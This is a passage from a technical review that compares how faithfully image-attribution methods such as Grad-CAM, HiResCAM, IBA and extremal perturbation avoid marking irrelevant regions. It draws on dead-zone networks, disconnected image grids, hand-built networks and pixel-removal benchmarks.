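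In the example images, noise separates the two patches, so a blurred heatmap can spill well beyond one patch without reaching the other. In a photograph, an irrelevant region often touches the relevant object, so the coarse grids of Grad-CAM and IBA mark the region's edge as important. The filler in an extremal perturbation mask also falls on grass or furniture in a photograph, and a viewer may mistake this for context that the network used. IBA estimates the normal level of each feature from ordinary pictures. Features of pure noise may be unusual by that standard and be assigned more bits than they would in a photograph, so IBA might do better on real pictures than its score suggests.

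More patches would bring the test closer to real scenes, but the number of equations N has to satisfy grows quickly, from two with two patches to 16 with five and 512 with ten. Each equation adds its own penalty to the loss. Khakzar and colleagues already found two penalties difficult to balance, and they name the interactions between additional features as the main obstacle to richer images.

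## Networks built so that some regions cannot matter

The generated null patches were only approximately irrelevant, and each added patch doubled the number of equations. Cutting connections inside the network avoids both problems. If every path from a pixel to the class score passes through a weight of zero, the pixel has exactly zero effect on the score, whatever the rest of the picture contains. Replacing it with noise, blur or black does not change the score, so the choice of reference input no longer matters. Any importance a heatmap assigns to such a pixel is an error of the method. The drawback is that the network has to be rewired, and the rewiring may itself create the conditions under which a method fails.

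### Grad-CAM on a random network

Taimeskhanov and colleagues start with a network small enough for a proof. It has one convolutional layer with V filters, a ReLU, max pooling (which keeps the largest value in each small block) and a linear layer that computes one class score. They set the linear layer's weights for the lower half of the pooled maps to zero, and draw the filters and all other weights at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ². The feature maps measure h × w before pooling and h′ × w′ after it. Write m for the patch of the picture under one position of the maps, and ‖m‖ for the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. The theorem states that, for V > 20, the expected Grad-CAM score at that position satisfies

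E[score] ≥ (V − 20)/√V · √(h′w′/(16π)) · τ²/(hw) · ‖m‖.

The right-hand side is positive wherever the patch is not completely black, including in the half of the picture that cannot affect the output.

In this network, Grad-CAM's weight for a channel is the sum of that channel's linear weights in the upper half, divided by hw. The linear weights are random with mean zero, so the sum is as likely to be negative as positive. Grad-CAM multiplies each channel's weight by activations that are never negative, so the total over all channels is also equally likely to have either sign. Grad-CAM then sets negative totals to zero, which makes the average positive.

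The argument does not depend on which half the position is in. Two patches with the same ‖m‖, one in each half, have the same expected score, so on average Grad-CAM does not distinguish the half that the network uses from the half that it cannot use. The argument also holds for a single filter, so the 20 in the theorem comes from how the bound is proved, and the fault can occur with fewer filters.

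The theorem describes an average over random networks, and in any one of them a given position has about an even chance of being blank. Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite work showing that training leaves a network close to its random starting point in certain regimes, but they treat the restriction to random weights as the proof's main limitation, so they also trained a realistic network.

### A trained network with a dead zone

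The trained network is a VGG16 without its last pooling layer, so its final feature maps have 14 × 14 positions. In the first dense layer, Taimeskhanov and colleagues fixed the weights for the lowest nine rows at zero and trained everything else on ImageNet. Those nine rows lie over the lowest 144 rows of pixels, but the convolutions carry information from some of these pixels upwards into the connected rows. The three layers of the last block carry it 48 pixels, and the earlier blocks add 24, 12, 4 and 2, for a total of 90. The remaining 144 − 90 = 54 rows of pixels, or 24% of the picture, form the dead zone, which has no path to the output.

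The masked network correctly classifies 66.5% of the ImageNet validation images, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the mask. The researchers say the loss is small because ImageNet photographs have their subject in the centre.

They then made two sets of 100 pictures, each with one picture for each of 100 animal classes. In the first set, the top 170 rows come from one photograph and the bottom 54 from another of the same class. The join is obvious, so for the second set they had the image generator DALL·E 3 draw one animal stacked on another of the same class, and cropped each picture so that the lower animal was mostly in the dead zone. Because both animals belong to the same class, this is a hard test for a method that marks the class wherever it appears.

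The score is the norm of the heatmap inside the dead zone divided by the norm of the whole heatmap, times 100. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared values. A perfect heatmap scores 0. A uniform one scores 100 × √(54/224), or about 49, so scores have to be compared with 49 rather than 100.

| Method | Weight for a channel | Joined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
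| Score-CAM | class score when only the channel's active region is visible | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | drop in the class score without the channel | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | average gradient | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | weighted sum of positive gradients | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| HiResCAM | separate gradient at each position | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Because the norm squares the values, a score of 22.7 doesn't mean that 22.7% of the brightness is in the dead zone. If the dead zone and the rest of the picture were each evenly bright, Grad-CAM's score would mean that the dead zone was about 41% as bright as the rest, and Grad-CAM++'s 28.8 would mean about 53%. Both are bright enough for a viewer to notice. The scores also vary a lot between pictures, with a reported spread of ±13.4 for Grad-CAM on the joined photographs. Eigen-CAM, another method of the family, scored 51.7 and 55.8, worse than a uniform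 heatmap.

All of the brightness in the dead zone comes from cells whose values the dense layer multiplies by zero. Stretching the coarse grid can't have spread it there from connected cells, because the lowest connected row of the feature maps ends 80 pixels from the top and the dead zone starts at row 171.

Ablation-CAM uses no gradients. It switches off each channel and measures how far the class score falls, yet it does hardly better than Grad-CAM, so gradients don't explain the problem either. Any method that gives a channel a single weight because of the upper animal will also mark the lower one, however accurately it measures that weight.

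### HiResCAM

HiResCAM, which Draelos and Carin proposed as a replacement for Grad-CAM, leaves out the averaging. It multiplies every activation by the gradient at the same position and then adds up the channels:

score = ReLU(Σᵥ Gᵥ ⊙ Bᵥ),

where Bᵥ is the map of channel v, Gᵥ is the gradient of the class score with respect to that map, and ⊙ multiplies the two position by position. In the two-location example with the dense weights (2, 0), this gives the correct (2, 0). In the masked network the gradient is exactly zero in the nine disconnected rows, which is why the dead zone stays dark.

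HiResCAM also leaves blank some regions that can affect the output. After stretching, its heatmap is blank from row 89 down, which is over 61% of the picture, although only 24% is irrelevant. The other 82 blank rows, 37% of the picture, can still influence the output through the wide windows of the connected cells above them. HiResCAM assigns their influence to those cells, which shifts it upwards in the picture. The error is missing rather than spurious importance, but someone who took the blank area as proof of irrelevance would be wrong about more than half of it.

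HiResCAM also shares the general weakness of gradients, which miss a pattern whose effect on the score has levelled off.

On a network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, the gradient is the same at every position of a feature map, so HiResCAM and Grad-CAM give the same heatmap at the last layer. Switching to HiResCAM therefore doesn't change the last-layer heatmap on a ResNet, and it removes a fault on a VGG16. Element-wise weighting is also used in segmentation, where a network labels every pixel. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) says that it improves spatial specificity there, and uses such a method as one of its baselines.

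### Grids of disconnected images

In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele built a test in which the irrelevant region depends on the class being explained, whereas a dead zone always covers the same strip of the picture. They arrange four ImageNet photographs in a 2 × 2 grid and pass each through the convolutional layers separately. Each photograph then gets its own copy of the classifying layers, with no connection to the other three photographs. When one explains the class of the top-left photograph using the top-left copy, only that photograph can have any importance.

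The score is the share of the positive importance that falls on the right photograph. A uniform heatmap scores 0.25 and a perfect one scores 1. Rao and colleagues used only photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. They put photographs of the same class in the top-left and bottom-right corners to detect methods that mark a class whether or not the output depends on it.

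They designed the test as a stricter version of an older one, which feeds the whole grid to an unaltered network. In the older test, all four photographs can influence every class score. Rao and colleagues show a grid with two breeds of dog in which the second dog changes the first dog's score, so a heatmap that marks both may be right. In the disconnected version, the other photographs cannot affect the score, and a heatmap that marks them is wrong. Blanking out the other photographs would not guarantee this, because the shape and position of a blank patch can still affect a network.

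Grad-CAM at the last layer did worse on the disconnected grids than on ordinary ones, because it marked both copies of the repeated class. For example, suppose a channel that detects this class has the activations (1, 0, 0, 1) over the four photographs, and the top-left classifier uses only the first activation, with a weight of 2. The gradient is (2, 0, 0, 0), its average is 0.5, and Grad-CAM returns (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5). Half of the importance falls on the fourth photograph, which cannot affect this classifier, so the score is 0.5. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient gives (2, 0, 0, 0) and a score of 1.

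In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) extended the original experiments on VGG11 and ResNet18 to five more networks. The results by layer were much the same in all seven. On ordinary grids, Grad-CAM located the right photograph well at the last layer and poorly at most earlier ones. At the input, Grad-CAM and its close relatives highlighted edges in all four photographs whatever the class, and their median score on VGG19 was below that of a uniform heatmap. On disconnected grids, Grad-CAM also improved towards the last layer but never became reliable.

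The fault appears in ResNets too because the test changes the layers after the feature maps. Grad-CAM's channel weights are exact when only pooling and a linear layer follow the maps, as in an ordinary ResNet, which pools over the whole picture. In the test, each classifier pools over its own quarter and ignores the rest, so a cell's influence depends on its position. The poor result for ResNet152 therefore applies to this modified network, and would carry over to an ordinary ResNet152 only at earlier layers, where position also matters.

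Methods that use the gradient at each position scored almost perfectly on the disconnected grids because the gradient with respect to a disconnected photograph is zero. Rao and colleagues point out that the product of activation and gradient at the last layer located objects about as well as Grad-CAM on ordinary grids, and they suggest it as an alternative. This product is the same as HiResCAM except for the ReLU.

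Two removal methods in the study, occlusion and RISE, are closer to extremal perturbation. Occlusion did well because covering a disconnected photograph does not change the network's output. RISE did badly. It shows the network 1,000 randomly masked versions of the picture and credits every visible pixel with the resulting score, so a disconnected pixel gets credit whenever it is visible together with a relevant one. A method that measures the network's real output can therefore still mark irrelevant regions as important if it credits pixels for effects they did not cause.

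Rao and colleagues also show that a region can be connected to the output and still be unable to change it. They add two neurons that collect the signals from the disconnected photographs, one with a positive sign and one with a negative sign, so the two cancel. The network's outputs stay the same for every picture, but one version of LRP now puts nearly all the importance on photographs that have no influence. LRP had done well in their main experiments, which did not include the extra neurons.

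A good score on the grids is only limited evidence that a heatmap is accurate. A heatmap that covered the top-left photograph evenly, grass and sky included, would score 1. Rao and colleagues describe the test as a coarse check that every faithful method should pass, and note that it doesn't measure whether the importance within the correct photograph is accurate.

### A network with hand-set weights

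Checking every pixel requires knowing what the network does with each one. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) know this because they set the network's weights by hand. Zhang, Li and Khakzar had earlier worked together on InputIBA, and Khakzar also led the 2022 test of nine methods, so AttributionLab is not fully independent of the other tests.

They first show why designing the pictures and training a network on them isn't enough. They trained a network on just two pictures, one for each class. The first had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle near the top left corner, and the second had a circle in the centre and another near the lower right corner. The network classified both correctly, and still did so when only the objects near the corners were left. With only the central objects it was right half the time, which is chance, so it had learned to ignore the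 centre.

The network in the main test decides which of four colours covers the most pixels. Its building block is a group of neurons that recognises a whole number N. Define

G_i(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1)),

which is 1 if the whole number x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. Then ReLU(G_{N−1}(x) − G_N(x)) is 1 only if x = N. For N = 5 and x = 5 it gives 1 − 0 = 1, and for x = 6 it gives 1 − 1 = 0. Three such groups check a pixel's red, green and blue values. A further neuron adds their outputs, subtracts 2 and applies a ReLU, so it is active only if all three match. Convolutional layers then count the matching pixels of each colour. The counts are the logits, and a softmax follows.

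Each picture has four patches in different colours on a very dark grey background. Within a patch, each pixel has an even chance of being the patch's colour or the background grey. A pixel of the winning colour counts as +1 because it raises the winning class's probability, a pixel of another colour counts as −1 because it lowers that probability, and a background pixel counts as 0. All pixels of the same colour matter equally because the network only counts how many there are of each colour.

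Zhang and colleagues score heatmaps by precision and recall. Precision (P) is the share of the heatmap's total importance that lies on relevant pixels; the rest is spurious. Recall (R) measures how much of the relevant area the heatmap marks, and how brightly. The F1 score combines them as 2PR/(P + R), and a method needs 0.5 to pass.

Grad-CAM, IBA and extremal perturbation all passed when the researchers counted only the pixels of the winning colour as relevant. They judged IBA the most faithful of the three, with high precision and recall. Grad-CAM had high recall but lost precision because its coarse map is stretched to the size of the picture. Extremal perturbation also had high recall but low precision, because its mask included pixels that did not help the class.

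Passing is weak evidence that a method keeps importance off irrelevant pixels. A heatmap with perfect recall reaches an F1 of 0.5 with a precision of only one third, so two thirds of its importance may lie on irrelevant pixels. The researchers also blurred the map of relevant pixels before comparing these three methods with it, to allow for their coarse heatmaps. Some allowance is reasonable, because half of the pixels inside a patch are background, and even a heatmap that covered the winning patch exactly would have a precision of only 0.5 on the sharp map. But blurring also reduces the penalty for importance that spills over the edge of the patch, which is the most common error of Grad-CAM and IBA.

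The rankings in the appendix show how much depends on such choices.

| Task | What counts as relevant | Grad-CAM | IBA | Extremal perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning colour | winning colour only | 8th of 8 | 2nd of 8 | 4th of 8 |
| Winning colour, network altered | all four colours | 5th of 8 | 8th of 8 | 7th of 8 |
| Counting white pixels | white pixels | 7th of 9 | 9th of 9 | 8th of 9 |

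Grad-CAM comes last in the first row although it passed the test, probably because this ranking uses the sharp map of relevant pixels. The test in the second row is unfair to all three methods, since their heatmaps leave out evidence against a class by design. The results in the third row are harder to excuse. In that task the network counts the white pixels in a black-and-white picture and returns the remainder after division by 30, so every white pixel matters equally. Zhang and colleagues also measured how well each method's heatmaps ranked white pixels above black ones. The best methods scored 0.98, Grad-CAM 0.88, extremal perturbation 0.78 and IBA 0.65, while random numbers scored 0.50. Zhang and colleagues suggest that IBA's objective, which uses the cross-entropy, suits classification better than this task.

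The reference input mattered as much as the method. Integrated gradients failed the test with black as the reference but passed with the true background, which looks almost identical to black but has red, green and blue values of 20 instead of 0. Zhang and colleagues also built in channels that respond unpredictably to any colour the design doesn't use, to imitate how a trained network behaves on unfamiliar input. Blurring a coloured patch produces such colours, so extremal perturbation may have done worse here than it would have with the true background as its reference.

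The researchers accept that their network does not fully resemble a trained one. They think one failure is enough to refute the claim that a method works for every network of that kind, though success on one network proves nothing about the rest.

### What IBA and extremal perturbation should do in a dead zone

Neither the dead-zone study nor the disconnected grids included IBA or extremal perturbation. The two methods' objectives give a fairly clear idea of how they would perform in these tests, but the following predictions are reasoned from those objectives, not measured.

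IBA should assign almost no importance to the dead zone. At the layer that Schulz and colleagues used in VGG-16, where each cell covers 8 × 8 pixels, the mask in the dense layer would cut off the lowest ten of the 28 rows from the output. In those rows, only the information penalty acts on IBA's own mask, so ten updates should remove nearly all the information. The dead zone covers only the lowest seven of these rows, and the other three are a wide enough margin for IBA's smoothing, which has a standard deviation of one cell.

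The Readout version of IBA would probably fail to keep importance off the dead zone at the bottom of the picture. Its small network predicts the mask with 1 × 1 filters, which apply the same rule at every position, so it can hardly learn that this region never matters. An animal in the dead zone produces much the same features as one above it and should get much the same importance, as it does with Grad-CAM.

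Whether extremal perturbation keeps importance off the dead zone depends on the size of the region it must select, because pixels there can only help fill out the required area. If that area is small, the smoothness of the mask should keep most of the filler close to the upper animal. The search will add pixels from the dead zone before any that lower the score when the area is large.

On the study's scale, a mask of zeros and ones would score 100 times the square root of the share of the mask that lies in the dead zone. A mask with 5% of its area there would score 22, about the same as Grad-CAM. The largest area on the standard list is 80% of the picture, but only 76% of the picture lies outside the dead zone, so even the best possible mask of that size would have about a twentieth of its area in the dead zone and score about 23.

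### Why the tests disagree

Grad-CAM came second of nine methods in the 2022 null-patch test, yet it marked a region that a trained network could not use. Extremal perturbation had the best null-patch score but low precision in AttributionLab. IBA came third in the null-patch test and was the most faithful of the three methods in AttributionLab. These results differ mostly because the tests define irrelevant regions differently and the networks have different final layers.

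| Test | Irrelevant region | What follows the feature maps | Which of the three it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null patches (2022) | patch that excites another class | pooling over the whole picture, very probably | all three |
| Dead zone | strip with an animal of the same class | dense layer | Grad-CAM |
| Disconnected grids | three other photographs, one of the same class | a separate classifier for each photograph | Grad-CAM |
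| AttributionLab | plain background | counting, with all positions treated alike | all three |

Grad-CAM did well where the rest of the network treats all positions alike and badly where it doesn't. The AttributionLab network treats them alike because it counts pixels wherever they are, although the paper doesn't make this connection. Its background also activates none of the colour channels, so Grad-CAM could mark background only by stretching its map, which is the fault the researchers found. The dead zone and the grids treat positions differently by design. Giving an ordinary ResNet a dead zone at its last layer requires changing how it pools, so any such test creates the condition under which Grad-CAM fails.

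How badly Grad-CAM misleads on an ordinary VGG16 is an open question. VGG16's dense layer weights positions differently but has no large block of zeros, so the error is probably smaller than in the masked network. The error could be nearly as large if a network had learned during training to ignore part of the image. Rao and colleagues mention models that learn to rely on one fixed region. One example might be a classifier for images from a fixed camera, in which the product always appears in the same corner.

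Extremal perturbation's two results are compatible because filler on the background lowers precision in AttributionLab but does not affect the null-patch score. The mask in AttributionLab covered 10% of the picture, so if the winning patch covered 5%, at least half of the mask had to be filler.

IBA's rise is partly due to AttributionLab penalising its competitors for filler and coarse grids, and partly due to the images used. The other three colours lower the probability of the winning class, so IBA's objective favours removing them, and anything it fails to remove from an even background adds few bits because the activations there are ordinary. The null patches also lower the class probability, but they produce strong and unusual activations, so removing them incompletely leaves more bits. An irrelevant object that stands out in a photograph is more like a null patch than like plain grey,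 so IBA's null-patch score of 0.211 is probably a better guide to how it handles such objects than its rank in AttributionLab.

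## Object boxes and pixel removal as indirect evidence

Experimenters can tell which regions are irrelevant in networks with dead zones or hand-set weights, but nobody uses those networks for real work. With an ordinary classifier and photograph, no one knows for certain which regions are irrelevant, so most papers rank heatmaps by indirect tests. Some tests check whether the heatmap marks the object a person outlined. Others remove pixels in order of their scores and measure how the prediction changes. Much of the published support for IBA and extremal perturbation comes from tests like these, in the papers that introduced the two methods.

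### Object boxes and the pointing game

Schulz and colleagues compute a box score. If the box around an object contains n pixels, they take the n highest-scoring pixels in the heatmap and measure what share lies inside the box. They used 11,849 ImageNet images whose boxes cover less than 33% of the picture. Random heatmaps score 0.167, so the average box covers about a sixth of the picture.

| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
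|---|---|---|
| IBA | 0.620 | 0.593 |
| IBA, Readout version | 0.484 | 0.437 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.468 | 0.419 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.465 | 0.399 |
| Random | 0.167 | 0.167 |

On ResNet-50, 38% of IBA's highest-scored pixels lie outside the object box, compared with 53.5% of Grad-CAM's. The network may use evidence outside the box, such as the tracks under a locomotive in an example from Schulz and colleagues, and may ignore some of what lies inside it, so these percentages don't measure how much of the importance is spurious.

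The box score can rank the worse of two heatmaps higher. Suppose a picture has 600 cells, the box around a cat covers 100 of them, and the network uses only the 20 cells that show the ears. A correct heatmap marks those 20 cells and gives all the others zero. The score uses the 100 highest-valued cells, so the other 80 are chosen at random from the ties, and about 11 of them fall inside the box. The correct heatmap therefore scores about 0.31. A heatmap that fills the box evenly scores 1, although 80% of its importance is on cells the network doesn't use.

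Resolution probably explains part of IBA's lead. A square covering a sixth of a 224 × 224 picture is about 91 pixels wide. That is less than three cells wide on the 7 × 7 grid in ResNet-50's last layer, but more than 11 cells wide on the 28 × 28 grid where Schulz and colleagues placed IBA's bottleneck. Grad-CAM would therefore spill over the edges of the box even if it marked the right cells.

Schulz and colleagues also tried dividing the importance inside the box by the heatmap's total. This accounts for the amount of importance, but a few pixels with extreme scores can dominate the sum. The plain gradient ranked first on ResNet-50 for this reason, so Schulz and colleagues dropped the measure.

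In the pointing game, a method makes a heatmap for each object class in a picture and scores a hit if the brightest point lies on an object of that class. Fong and colleagues compared extremal perturbation with Grad-CAM on two collections of photographs, VOC07 (4,952 test images) and COCO14 (about 50,000 validation images). The table gives the percentage of hits, with results for a subset of difficult images in brackets.

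| Photographs and network | Extremal perturbation | Grad-CAM | Always the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC07, VGG16 | 88.0 (76.1) | 86.6 (74.0) | 69.6 (42.4) |
| VOC07, ResNet50 | 88.9 (78.7) | 90.4 (82.3) | 69.6 (42.4) |
| COCO14, VGG16 | 51.5 (45.9) | 54.2 (49.0) | 27.8 (19.5) |
| COCO14, ResNet50 | 56.5 (51.5) | 57.3 (52.3) | 27.8 (19.5) |

Extremal perturbation leads only on VOC07 with VGG16. Fong and colleagues also gave it some advantage by choosing smaller mask areas for COCO14, where the objects are smaller, and Grad-CAM has no comparable setting. On VOC07, a method that always points at the centre of the image is right 69.6% of the time without using the network.

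A hit depends only on the location of one pixel, so Grad-CAM could score a hit with its peak on the dog and half of the remaining importance on irrelevant grass. Misses are more informative when a picture contains several classes, since a peak on the wrong object may mean that the method lacks class sensitivity. But the network may also have used that object, for example by taking a rider as evidence for a horse.

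### Deletion, insertion and degradation

Removal tests at least measure how the network responds to changes in the image. Deletion replaces the pixels the heatmap scores highest first and plots the class score as more pixels are replaced. A good heatmap makes the curve fall quickly, so a smaller area under it is better. Insertion starts from a blurred or blank image and restores the highest-scored pixels first, so the score should rise quickly and a larger area is better.

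Schulz and colleagues' degradation score combines two orders of removal. They divide the picture into tiles, add up the heatmap's scores in each tile, and replace the tiles one after another with a constant value. They do this once from the highest-scored tile down and once from the lowest-scored tile up. At each step, they rescale the class probability p to

s = (p − b) / (t − b),

where t is the average top probability for intact pictures and b is the average for fully degraded ones. The final score is the area between the two curves. Removing the lowest-scored tiles first produces the same pictures as insertion in reverse order, provided both use the same filling.

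With tiles of 8 × 8 pixels on ResNet-50, IBA scored 0.572, guided Grad-CAM 0.565 and Grad-CAM 0.536. With 14 × 14 tiles, guided Grad-CAM was slightly ahead of IBA. On VGG-16, IBA led with 0.582, against 0.555 for guided Grad-CAM and 0.510 for Grad-CAM. Schulz and colleagues had tuned IBA's settings using this same score, which makes its lead less impressive. Guided Grad-CAM scored well despite having failed the weight randomisation test, which is a reason to be cautious about the score.

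Removing tiles in order of importance is limited as a test for spurious importance because it uses only their ranking and ignores how much importance each one receives. Sensitivity-n (Ancona et al., 2018) takes these amounts into account. It sets n random pixels to zero, adds up their heatmap scores, and records how far the logit falls. It repeats this for many random sets of n pixels and reports the correlation between the summed scores and the drops in the logit.

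To illustrate the difference, suppose a picture has ten tiles. Two evidence tiles each supply half of the class score, and the other eight are null. Heatmap P marks only the two evidence tiles. Heatmap Q scores the evidence tiles 1 and three null tiles 0.9, while heatmap R scores those three null tiles 1 and the evidence tiles 0.9. Heatmap S marks only one evidence tile. Unmarked tiles score zero, and the table averages over the possible orderings of tied tiles.

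| Heatmap | Importance on null tiles | Area, highest first | Area, lowest first | Degradation score | Sensitivity-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.00 |
| Q | 57% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.56 |
| R | 63% | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.44 |
| S | 0% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.67 |

Removing the lowest-scored tiles first cannot detect the importance that Q places on null tiles. The unmarked tiles are removed first, then the three marked null tiles, and the class score stays at its full value until only the evidence is left, as it does for P. The curve for R falls early only because the evidence tiles are removed sixth and seventh. The class score is already zero when R's null tiles are removed. The curve for S also falls early, although S has no spurious importance. The degradation score therefore rates Q twice as highly as S, even though more than half of Q's importance is on null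 tiles.

Sensitivity-n separates P from Q because a marked null tile raises a set's total but causes no extra drop. Schulz and colleagues found low correlations in practice, though, only up to about 0.1 when they removed single pixels and up to about 0.3 with 8 × 8 tiles. IBA did best on both networks once they removed more than 2% of the pixels.

In the same paper, two removal tests gave very different results for occlusion with 8 × 8 tiles. Its sensitivity-n score was nearly perfect for small n, but its degradation score on ResNet-50 was only 0.162. Occlusion measures the effect of removing one tile from an otherwise complete picture, which is almost exactly what sensitivity-n measures when n is small. The degradation test removes many tiles together, which reveals redundant evidence that occlusion misses.

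### Pictures unlike the training data

The main objection to all these tests is that the altered pictures are unlike anything the network was trained on, which can lower the class score by itself. This is a particular problem for detecting spurious importance. If a method highlights a null region and the grey tiles that replace it lower the score, the test counts the region as correctly highlighted.

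Zhang and colleagues measured the effect in AttributionLab, where the relevant pixels are known. They ranked attribution methods by how accurately the heatmaps marked the pixels of the winning colour, then by insertion, deletion and sensitivity-n. They did this for two versions of their network, one that reacts unpredictably to unfamiliar colours and one that ignores them. The table gives the rank correlation between each test's ranking and the ranking by accuracy.

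| Test | Unfamiliar colours disturb the network | They have no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity-n | 0.65 | 0.81 |

With the disturbance, the insertion ranking was practically unrelated to the true one. Unfamiliar inputs cannot fully explain insertion's poor results, because it reached only 0.42 without them. Another cause may be that insertion ignores the amounts of importance, which would fit the better results for sensitivity-n.

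The order of the three tests is less certain than it looks in the table. If the comparison covered eight methods, as the ranking of heatmaps for the winning colour in the paper's appendix did, a correlation must exceed about 0.74 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Only sensitivity-n without the disturbance has a correlation above that. The results are a good reason to distrust removal tests, but only weak evidence about which one is best.

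### Retraining the network

One response is to retrain the network on the altered pictures so that they become familiar to it. The best-known version is remove and retrain (ROAR), which Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019. It deletes the highest-scored pixels from every picture and trains a new network on what remains. If the new network is inaccurate, the heatmap must have highlighted the important pixels.

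Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution*, found that the shape of the removed region can reveal the class. For example, a network might have to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. An accurate heatmap marks the object, so deleting the marked pixels leaves a hole on the same side. A network retrained on these pictures can tell the side from the hole, so its accuracy stays high and the accurate heatmap looks useless.

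Rong and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a ResNet-18 only on black-and-white masks showing which pixels a heatmap had selected. With masks from the most revealing method, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full pictures.

To make the holes hard to see, they replace each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours (1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one) and add a little noise. With a constant filling, the rankings from highest-first and lowest-first removal had a correlation of about zero. The new filling raised it to 0.59 with retraining and 0.54 without. It also made retraining nearly unnecessary, since the rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.86 for highest-first removal and 0.95 for lowest-first. Evaluating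 one method without retraining took 42 seconds instead of 100 minutes.

Rong and colleagues tested only variants of integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM, IBA and extremal perturbation produce smoother heatmaps, whose outlines might reveal less, but the position of the removed pixels could still reveal information.

Evidence shared by several classes causes a second leak. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin et al., AAAI 2026) points out that a feature can raise a class's logit and still lower its probability. Suppose pointed ears add 1 to the dog logit and 3 to the wolf logit. If both logits start at 0, the dog probability drops from 0.5 to 0.12, so the ears get a negative score for "dog". Removing the highest-scoring pixels first then leaves the ears in the picture, and the retrained network learns to recognise dogs by them.

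Cai and colleagues deleted 90% of the pixels in pictures from three small collections and retrained, and all three of the methods they tested looked worse than random deletion. Hooker and colleagues had reported that many popular methods did no better than random. Ranking pixels by the absolute value of their scores deals with this leak, but only for methods that produce negative scores. Grad-CAM, IBA and extremal perturbation give evidence against a class a score at or near zero, so taking the absolute value changes nothing and the shared features stay in the picture. The retraining test in which Grad-CAM and extremal perturbation did slightly better than InputIBA may have had both leaks.

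Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the highest-scored pixels and delete the rest. They adjust only the final layer of the original network, which they estimate is 100 times faster than training a new one. A complementary test deletes the pixels with the largest absolute scores, and the area between the two accuracy curves measures how well a method separates relevant pixels from irrelevant ones. On ImageNet, integrated gradients scored 21.50 for ResNet50 but 3.31 for SwinT, a vision transformer. A smoothed version scored about 30 for both.

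The keeping test can penalise spurious importance, because keeping pixels from a null region leaves room for fewer pixels that contain evidence. But the adjusted final layer may learn to use a region that the original network ignored, such as the pasture around a cow, and a heatmap would then score better for marking it. Cai and colleagues also defend their tests partly by noting that integrated gradients scores best on the small collections, as they expected from theory, but a comparison with known null regions would be more convincing. They tested only gradient-based methods, so there are no results from the new tests yet for Grad-CAM, IBA or extremal perturbation.

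### Optimising the curves directly

In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) accept insertion and deletion as the goal and train a network to do well on them. Their method, Ra-NEM, works in four steps.

1. A second network reads the classifier's hidden features and gives every pixel a score. The classifier itself stays fixed.
2. The software adds random noise to the scores, draws a random number k, and keeps the k highest-scored pixels.
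3. It fills the other pixels with zeros, blur or noise and computes the probability of the original class.
4. It adjusts the second network to raise that probability.

Every value of k is equally likely, so the average probability over many draws estimates the area under the insertion curve. After training, producing a heatmap takes about 0.004 seconds.

Møller and colleagues compared methods on 1,000 ImageNet pictures by subtracting the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve. They tested Grad-CAM++ but not plain Grad-CAM, and they ran extremal perturbation with a mask area of 10%. They found no version of IBA for vision transformers, although Hong and colleagues had published one in 2025.

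| Method | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | VGG16 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.468 | 0.395 | 0.506 |
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.253 | 0.532 | 0.336 |
| IBA | 0.531 | 0.311 | 0.522 | – |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.484 | 0.321 | 0.502 | 0.254 |
| Extremal perturbation | 0.436 | 0.251 | 0.474 | 0.384 |

IBA scores above extremal perturbation on all three convolutional networks and is close to the top on VGG16. Ra-NEM ranks only fifth of nine on VGG16, although it was trained for this kind of score. Møller and colleagues suggest this is because it predicts each heatmap without checking it against the picture, a weakness it shares with IBA's Readout version.

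A method can score high in this table and still assign importance to irrelevant regions. RISE comes second on ResNet50, but it marked disconnected photographs in Rao and colleagues' grids. The deletion half of the score may do little to detect this problem. The paper's text describes removing the most relevant pixels first, but its formula removes the least relevant first. If the code follows the formula, both halves are insertion curves with different fillings, and neither would penalize a heatmap like Q. Only the order of the values in a Ra-NEM heatmap is meaningful, as Møller and colleagues acknowledge, so a null pixel may look almost as bright as the evidence.

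A removal score may also be weaker evidence when the method was trained to optimise it. Cai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wang and Wang, who found that such training can produce an order of removal that changes the prediction as much as possible without reflecting how the model works. Møller and colleagues try to guard against this by training Ra-NEM with three fillings for the removed pixels. The filling still affects the score. On ConvNeXt, Ra-NEM scored 0.466 with zeros but 0.261 with blur, though it stayed ahead of RISE and integrated gradients with every filling.

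Extremal perturbation is at a disadvantage in this comparison, as Møller and colleagues also note, because it selects a set of pixels and does not rank them. With a mask of 10%, the other 90% of the pixels are nearly tied, so their order is largely arbitrary. A single ranking may also not be right for every mask size. Suppose patch C alone gives a score of 0.5, patches A and B give 0.2 each alone, and A and B together give 1, more than any other pair. The best single patch is C, but the best pair is A and B, so no ranking is right for both sizes. Extremal perturbation can find both answers because it searches separately for each area, but a test with one mask per picture uses only one of them.
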